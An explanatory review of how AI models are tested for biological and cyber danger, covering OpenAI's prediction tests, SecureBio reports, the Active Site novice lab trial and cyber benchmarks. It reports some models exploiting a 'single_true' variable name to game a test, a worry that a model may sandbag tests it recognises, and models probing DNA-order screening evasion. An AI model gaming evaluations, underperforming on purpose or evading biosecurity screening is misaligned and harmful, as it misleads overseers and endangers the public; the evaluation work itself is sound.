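OpenAI thinks two of its four novice-level tests, TroubleshootingBench and the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. Astra scored only 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but a test can stop being useful for safety decisions well before models reach 100%. Once new models routinely exceed the threshold, a score above it no longer distinguishes a model that could help a novice make a weapon from one that couldn't.

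When a model outscores experts on a biology test, the developer can no longer use that test to rule the danger out, but hasn't shown that the danger exists. The test questions were described by specialists who knew which details mattered, whereas a novice in the lab would have to notice those details. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, similarly criticizes many existing benchmarks for using charts and images chosen for scientific papers, when daily lab work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's alternative, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks with raw data.

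The evidence suggests that the models know the biology and are not just good at multiple-choice tests. SecureBio made a second version of the VCT that is harder to answer with shortcuts, and Astra scored 57.7% on it, against 57.8% on the original. The models' knowledge also extends to more dangerous subjects. Astra scored 65.9% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers poxviruses and altered influenza viruses and coronaviruses, among others. The main remaining uncertainty is whether people can turn this knowledge into results.

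Harder questions don't solve the problem. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 questions about things that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that Sol scored 68%, higher than any human expert. Astra, the later model, scored 61.6%. The more obscure the knowledge, the less likely it is to be what holds a beginner back, so a test can be too hard for current models and still have little to do with whether a novice could grow a virus.

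Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands people's ability to do harm. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a preprint on how far existing measurements are from estimating that risk.

### Harder tests, based on laboratory results

OpenAI's Critical level is mainly about experts making something new, so the company needs tests of a different skill. It expects the obstacles to include coming up with creative ideas and designing a novel pathogen, and its four current tests address the second. In each, the model makes predictions about a biological system, and OpenAI compares them with laboratory measurements. Three of the tests use unpublished results, so the model can't have memorised them.

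The first concerns adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Many changes to the virus's protein shell, or capsid, stop it from packaging its DNA. The model gets 5,000 variants with their measured packaging rates and predicts the rates of another 1,100. It can use programming tools and web search. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. A simple method using ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288.

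The protein-function test uses 411 variants of a human protein called SHP2, each with a single change. The model gets measurements for about half of the variants and predicts the rest. OpenAI kept the well-studied variants out of the half to be predicted. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The third test is the one on how readily bat coronaviruses enter cells. In the last test, viruses that infect bacteria evolve for 30 days alongside plasmids, which are small rings of bacterial DNA. After each day's results, the model estimates how likely every possible mutation is to appear later. A lower score is better, because the score rises when the model gives less probability to the mutations that do appear.

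| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The argument for taking the misses seriously is that these tasks should be easier than designing a pathogen. For SHP2, a well-known protein, OpenAI argues that a model that can't predict the effect of one change, even when given half of the measurements, is unlikely to be good at open-ended design.

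How reassuring this is depends on the thresholds. OpenAI relied at least partly on expert opinion for all four, and it calls three of them difficult to set and the capsid figure preliminary. Better predictions save an experimenter some failed attempts, and this benefit grows gradually as the score rises, with no obvious jump at a correlation of 0.600. At 0.528, Astra is already well above the simple ESM-2 method and might save a skilled team a good deal of work.

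A threshold can also be impossible to reach, because laboratory measurements contain noise that even a perfect understanding of the biology wouldn't predict. If noise limited every predictor to 0.55 on the capsid test, no model could reach 0.600, and failing to reach it wouldn't be evidence of how dangerous the model is. Developers could check for this with a positive control, by giving the same task to the best specialist team or software they can find.

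OpenAI based its threshold for the evolution test partly on a statistical baseline that uses mutations seen repeatedly in other lines of the experiment. Astra is given only the line it is predicting, up to the current day, so its shortfall may come partly from having less data. The shortfall is still large. If the score is an average per mutation and uses natural logarithms, a predictor at the threshold assigns about 24 times as much probability as Astra does to the mutations that occur.

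OpenAI ran three of the four tests on both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version, and the differences give a rough idea of how much the scores vary. The helpful-only version did worse on protein function (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better on the other two, so refusals don't explain the misses. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529 on capsids, 0.30 on protein function and 0.43 on cell entry, so Astra clearly improved only on protein function.

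The tests also leave out the expert whom a Critical model would help. A specialist could correct the model's mistakes, run other software and do experiments between predictions, so a model that failed all four prediction tests could still be useful to them. SecureBio's scientists questioned a helpful-only version of Sol about sensitive topics and judged that it gave "meaningful expert uplift", although its limited judgement meant that it still needed human input. This was their impression, with no comparison group, but it comes closer to the situation that the threshold describes.

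### Two tests that OpenAI retired

Both of OpenAI's retired Critical tests had produced low scores, and both had flaws that made those scores hard to interpret.

In the first, the model saw five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target and had to identify those that did. Exactly one did, but the instructions didn't reveal this. When OpenAI read the models' transcripts, it found that some interim versions had inferred this from the name of a variable on the test computer, which included the phrase "single_true".

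Someone who doesn't know how many of the five attach has 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Knowing that only one attaches raises that to 20%. The clue alone could therefore give a model with no knowledge of proteins a score two-thirds as high as OpenAI's 30% threshold.

Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, and Sol scored 7.6%. If only exact answers earned credit, these scores are worse than picking one protein at random. The zero may therefore reflect how Astra answered (perhaps by naming several proteins, or none) as much as what it knew. Later, in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its GPT-6 models had designed proteins, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. Designing a protein is a different task from choosing among five close relatives, so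 the results don't contradict each other, but the later result shows that the zero didn't mean these models were no use for designing such proteins.

In the second test, the model had to design DNA that binds strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. It started from 3,000 random letters of DNA and tried to beat Ledidi, a freely available design program, on 550 tasks. OpenAI's threshold was a 90% win rate, and Astra's was 11.3%.

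Other AI models, mostly from a family called BPNet, predicted how well each design would bind, and those predictions determined the winner. No laboratory measured whether the DNA worked. A model could therefore have scored well by learning to exploit BPNet's mistakes, and a design that BPNet rated poorly might have worked in a real cell. OpenAI expected this problem to get worse as models improved, and moved its effort to tests based on laboratory data.

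### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Some of the most useful software for designing proteins is AI, and its makers may restrict access if it could also help design a weapon. Such restrictions are less effective if a general-purpose model can rebuild the software from a published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. It gives a coding agent training data, limited information about a tool, and fixed time and computing power, with no internet access. The agent has to design and train its own version of the tool, which is then scored on unseen data.

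Agents did well on some tools and poorly on a highly complex one. The code for some of the tools is public, so an agent might be reproducing it from memory. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence consistent with memorisation. An agent that reproduces a public tool adds little to the threat, because anyone can download that tool. Rebuilding a restricted tool would be more worrying, so the test also includes one with unpublished code.

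SecureBio's ReproBAIT results for OpenAI's models show how easily scores from different reports can mislead. On the same six tasks, Sol recovered 69% of the original tools' performance and the helpful-only version of Astra recovered 83%, an improvement of 14 percentage points. SecureBio's report on Sol gives an average of 82%, so comparing that figure with the 83% in Astra's system card would hide almost all of the improvement. The helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra later scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so some of its versions of the tools were better than the published ones.

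These tasks cover more of a researcher's work than question sets do, but only the work done on a computer. Someone with a rebuilt protein-design tool still needs to know what to design and have a laboratory to make it in.

SecureBio's test of screening evasion is closer to misuse. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences, and the model tries to get past such checks. Sol's helpful-only version reliably found a known method that worked against one commercial screening program but would be inconvenient to use. Scores for helpful-only versions have since levelled off, at 72.6% for Sol, 72.8% for Astra and 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

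Other developers use SecureBio's tests too. According to a reference page titled *SecureBio*, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included the VCT, a screening-evasion test and longer virology tasks that SecureBio helped develop. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but a flaw in one could mislead several companies in the same way.

### What the GPT-6.2 tests add

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the model's biology rating at High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests, with a little progress on the Critical-level ones. He worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. He doubts that it belongs at Critical but isn't confident. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes, with no large jump in ability.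 Its most important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of screening-evasion requests, whereas previous models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one.

Despite OpenAI's doubts about TroubleshootingBench, its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-sciences model, still lists the test, along with the four prediction tests. OpenAI has also begun to test abilities that these tests leave out. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the new work in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

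One new test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. This ability could save an expert a lot of wasted effort, but 21 results are too few to measure it precisely. If OpenAI simply counted correct yes-or-no predictions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately.

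A third test, by the company Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of work in a well-equipped automated laboratory. Without human guidance, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the results. The test corresponds to the other route to Critical, in which a model completes the whole engineering cycle by itself. OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for this test, so no score can count as a pass or a miss.

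OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with ideas for new biological threats. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is the most direct evidence so far on the creative obstacle, and it is somewhat reassuring. But the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. OpenAI's Critical threshold for novel threats is about whether a model helps an expert, who could write much better prompts and recognise a promising idea in a mediocre answer.

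## Do people do better at biological work with AI than without it?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, ran the largest test of this question in a laboratory. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI did no better overall than people with only the internet. It is harder to tell what this shows about the danger, because very few people in either group succeeded.

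### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. Then 76 participants were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that developers use to block dangerous conversations.

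Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff trained them only in safety. For each task they got a goal but no procedure, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post on them or message anyone for help.

There were five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two plasmids from pieces of DNA, using cells to produce a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from scratch. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

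Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it.

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Plasmid assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
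| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, which would mean no difference. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because leaving out people who dropped out can unbalance the groups, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

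Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few extra people who get started can raise several counts at once. When they analysed only the furthest step each person reached, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI had helped people get further.

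### What nine successes can show

The uplift for the core sequence was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9), so AI may have made people less likely to complete it, or it may have helped up to seven more people in every hundred do so. Only nine people completed the sequence, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

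Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. Based on pilot simulations, they predicted that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 150 participants, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. They expected the largest gain in plasmid assembly, from 58.5% without AI to 85.5% with it, but fewer than one in five people in either group completed that task.

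With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a baseline of 6.6%, doubling the odds raises the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them raises it to about 17%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do this work, the trial would probably have missed it. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result.

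After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1.

The Bayesian interval happens to have the same upper limit as the table's interval for the core sequence, 0.24 to 2.62, but the table's interval depends only on how many people in each group completed all three core tasks. The Bayesian interval is a prediction for a new task that nobody in the trial attempted, and the model behind it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the AI group did slightly worse on it, because the model also uses results from tasks on which that group did better.

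The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for novices like these with mid-2025 models is probably below about 13%. If it had been 27%, four or fewer successes would have had about a one in a million chance of occurring. So these models almost certainly didn't enable a large share of novices to do the core work in eight weeks.

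The 27% figure is a forecast. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and the differences between them are uncertain.

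The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems right, since an untrained person building a virus is only one way such an outbreak could start.

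The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or use the product of one task in the next. The virus they made is also generally considered simpler to produce than influenza. But they weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

### Was the problem the advice or the hands?

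Some people thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. If a lack of this knowledge held the participants back, better models might not help much, because a chatbot can't practise for them. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough.

The AI group's notebooks and conversations offer some evidence. For the plasmid task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. This can be done on a computer by comparing sequences, so it doesn't require practical lab skills. According to the original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to make both plasmids, which seemed to mean that the other 44 had failed at the lab work.

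Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that this was misleading. Many of the 56 had requested incorrect pieces of DNA along with the correct ones. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their final attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original records.

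Model errors caused many of the problems in the bad plans. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request sooner than people without it, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right things.

Of the 29 people who used a workable plan, 17 failed and 12 (41%) finished the task. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the others, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

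How long the result stays relevant depends on what caused the failures. People still need weeks or months to develop manual skill, but a new model can correct its predecessor's mistakes as soon as it is released. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle poorly written prompts much better, so they conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

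Better answers from a model won't necessarily help more novices succeed, and reading old notebooks can't settle whether they would. A better answer helps only if the novice asks the question, follows the advice and gets past whatever goes wrong next. The internet group did about as badly at the plasmid task without a model, so wrong advice explains why AI didn't help more, but not why the task was so hard. Even with perfect plasmids, most people might still have failed at virus production, which only 18% of the AI group managed.

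### Larger gains on a computer

When the work is done entirely on a computer, AI helps novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, including SecureBio's virology and human-pathogen tests. Participants had an hour and a half for some questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, did the longer coding tasks, each with or without AI.

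Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and their accuracy rates, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, differ by a factor of about 3.4. Either way, the improvement is large but starts from a very low level, and novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

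Novices with AI beat experts without AI on some tests. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts. On the human-pathogen test, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without AI and 31.0% for experts. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the AI-assisted novices' 25.3%. Because the same ten people produced all the written answers, these results are better evidence about the tasks than about novices in general.

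AI didn't help on the longest task, planning the construction of a virus. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right information, and it helps people less when they already have it.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular-biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Novices would have done much better on these tests by submitting the best model's answers. The one clear exception was a general test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. However,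 a few participants had found questions from that test online, so this is weak evidence that people improved on the models' work.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring would have been a bad strategy in Active Site's laboratory, where the models often chose the wrong DNA. How much to trust a model depends on how often it is right about the question at hand, which is hard for a novice to judge.

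Novices also missed some of the help that was available. In Active Site's trial, people sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have shown what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. (It is easier to learn how to handle a flask by watching someone do it than by reading a description.)

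It isn't clear that more use of AI would have made a difference. Heavier users of the models had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with either a substantial benefit or none.

Zhang and colleagues also draw a conclusion about safeguards from the finding that 89.6% of participants with AI mentioned no difficulty getting past them in what they wrote. But participants whose questions never triggered a refusal would have had no difficulty to mention, so the figure doesn't show that 89.6% of people can get past safeguards that block their questions.

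### How hard is laboratory work to learn?

The dispute about tacit knowledge is partly about what the term covers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish muscle memory, expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, and knowledge that a team shares. They argue that biosecurity professionals overestimate the barrier because they group easy skills with hard ones. They estimate that someone can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise common problems such as contamination, takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

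Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic skills. They note that American institutions award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year, and that thousands of students, some still at school, take part in an annual competition to engineer living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn to do laboratory work. But most of them had teachers and procedures already known to work, so it's weaker evidence of what a person could do alone.

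Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the best-known case on the other side in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of weapons programmes. She argues that even well-funded programmes struggled because the know-how they needed belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and was easily lost when people moved or managers kept them apart. That argument applies most strongly to large programmes making weapons in quantity. Someone who only needed to grow a small amount of a contagious virus might manage without much of this knowledge.

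Active Site's results partly support both sides. Half of the participants reached a strict standard of pipetting within about three days. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or AI, which many people would have expected to require hands-on instruction. But few could complete the whole core sequence. The virologists had expected 30% of novices to do so without AI, more than four times the actual rate. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it was at first, which could also affect the time estimates from SecureBio's scientists.

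The successes were concentrated in the same few people, which the averages don't show. In the internet group, 18% assembled the plasmids and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. This matters for judging the danger because an attack needs only one capable person, and a trial designed to measure the average novice includes very few such people.

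A smaller trial had results more favourable to AI. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Over about three days, the recruits had to put a plasmid into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still appear about a quarter of the time.

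After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, but the successes it reports for each attempt add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial can't show what novices would have achieved by themselves.

The most useful findings from Los Alamos are about the problems people had when using AI. In preparatory work with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Volunteers also found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. o1 didn't make the red-button mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

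Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like this should focus on describing how AI helps or misleads people, because results vary too much between people for significance tests to be useful. The plasmid task supports them, since it took a close reading of notebooks to explain what happened. But a developer deciding whether a model gives "meaningful help to novices" needs to know how much it helps, and a study of ten people can't measure that. Their advice to choose tasks that almost nobody can do without AI is also risky. If AI raises the success rate on such tasks only slightly, most people in both groups will fail, as they did in Active Site's trial, and the researchers will learn little.

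A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with their lab work, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. These researchers already have the manual skills that novices lack, so inexperience can't be the whole reason why AI helps less in a laboratory.

### Novices or experts?

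Novices are easier to study than experts because they are plentiful and fairly interchangeable, whereas a new postdoctoral researcher and someone with 20 years in virology may have little in common. But novices may not be the right people to study.

One reason to study experts is that a model will probably become useful to them before it can guide a beginner through the same work, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If developers wait for trials to show that novices can build viruses with AI, people with some training may by then have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attackers have also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate education in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

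The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, but the expected number among 300,000 trained biologists would be 0.3. On these figures, novices would be the greater danger unless a trained biologist was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible for a weapon that is hard enough to make, but much less likely for the simplest ones, so the right group to study depends on the weapon.

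Most trials with experts have tested planning, which researchers can do at a desk. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes one that OpenAI ran with GPT-4 in 2024. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked on parts of a plan for a biological attack, with or without the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results only weakly support the idea that experts make better use of AI.

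Anthropic has found larger effects with later models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that PhD-level biologists with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task as those who had only the internet. In a trial described in the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), experts planning a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

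It's hard to tell from those scores how much danger AI adds. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of a single mistake. If every plan would fail, with or without AI, the uplift in the chance of success is zero. But an expert would test the plan, find the mistake and try again, so starting from a better plan could save months of work. A trial that ends when people hand in their plans can't measure that saving.

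Anthropic has also acted on much smaller trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants, and that Anthropic's own trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A small trial can be a reasonable basis for adding safeguards but a poor reason to remove them, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones.

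There seems to be no randomized trial of experts doing the physical work. To account for differences between experts, a trial could have each of them do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and compare each expert's two results. Measuring success at designing something new would still be difficult. A senior author on the Active Site trial argues in a post for METR, an AI evaluation group, that researchers should start piloting expert studies now because they will need several attempts to get the methods right.

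### Keeping up with the models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to the METR post, LAB-Bench probably cost more than that to develop, and a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Speed is also a problem, because four new leading models came out during the eight weeks participants spent in the laboratory.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. Between trials, developers would keep using benchmarks to test each new model. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it already offered, but not on one that people had already downloaded.

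The post also warns that trials may underestimate what AI will do outside them, because people learn to use a model better over time and other companies build tools that make it easier to use. In a trial, a participant's poor use of the model lowers the result just as much as a wrong answer from the model does. The result is a correct measure of what these novices could do that summer, but a poor guide to what a patient and skilled user could do with the same model.

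Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but results from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models don't appear to have been published yet. After seeing the first results, but before the reanalysis of the plasmid task, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given how wrong the first round of forecasts had been. Some of this agreement may be because forecasters had seen each other's answers by then.

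Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a much worse result. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%, about twice as high as before. A repeat study of the same size would very likely detect a difference that large, but it could easily miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

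## What do cyber tests show about attacks on real systems?

Cyber tests are more direct evidence of danger than biology tests. A cyberattack happens on computers, so a model can carry out the whole attack itself, whereas even with excellent advice from a model on biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work. A program can check whether the cyberattack worked, and evaluators can run the test on the same browsers, databases and operating systems that banks and hospitals use. Even so, cyber test scores have both overstated and understated the danger.

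### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are isolated puzzles. In a capture-the-flag challenge, evaluators hide a secret piece of text, the flag, in a small program or system, and the model has to break in and read it. Other puzzles test a single skill. In SRE-Bench, the model has to figure out how a program works from its compiled form, without the source code. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag challenges and another older test because models were scoring close to the maximum.

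The next level is exploiting a known flaw. For each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. The model has to use the flaw to take control of the program, but it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. ExploitGym has 869 tasks of this kind, including 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out is harder. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that models now solve a growing share of the established benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks less useful for measuring what the strongest models can do. Irregular's alternative uses real software and devices, with no planted flaws or prepared route in. This makes the test realistic, but some challenges may have no solution.

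The most demanding tests require a complete attack. In a cyber range, a model must find a way in, move from one machine to another and reach a goal. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model must also plan and recover from mistakes.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges (network attack) | Short, well-defined attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
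| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function, with four tries at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all unpublished, in software like OpenAI's internal tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Break the security of real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack (average success) | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | Take over a hardened company network | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every completed run |

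The two models perform almost equally on short network attacks but very differently on Zero Energy. This can happen because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps and one failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete about 4% of its attacks, while a model that succeeds 99% of the time will complete about 74%. Attackers can often retry a failed step, so the real gap may be smaller, but it can still be large.

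### What the automatic check leaves out

Cyber tests can check success automatically and very strictly. ExploitGym creates a new flag for each run, and the model has to retrieve it by running its own code on the target, so it can't use a memorised flag or get credit for a plausible plan. By contrast, SecureBio's experts could read Astra's answer about evading DNA screening without knowing whether it would work.

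Even in cyber, grading can depend partly on a model's judgement, because a flag proves that the model got in but not how. ExploitGym also uses an AI judge to confirm that the model exploited the intended flaw. On SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 confirmed flaws in two browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the record of the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant code stops the attack.

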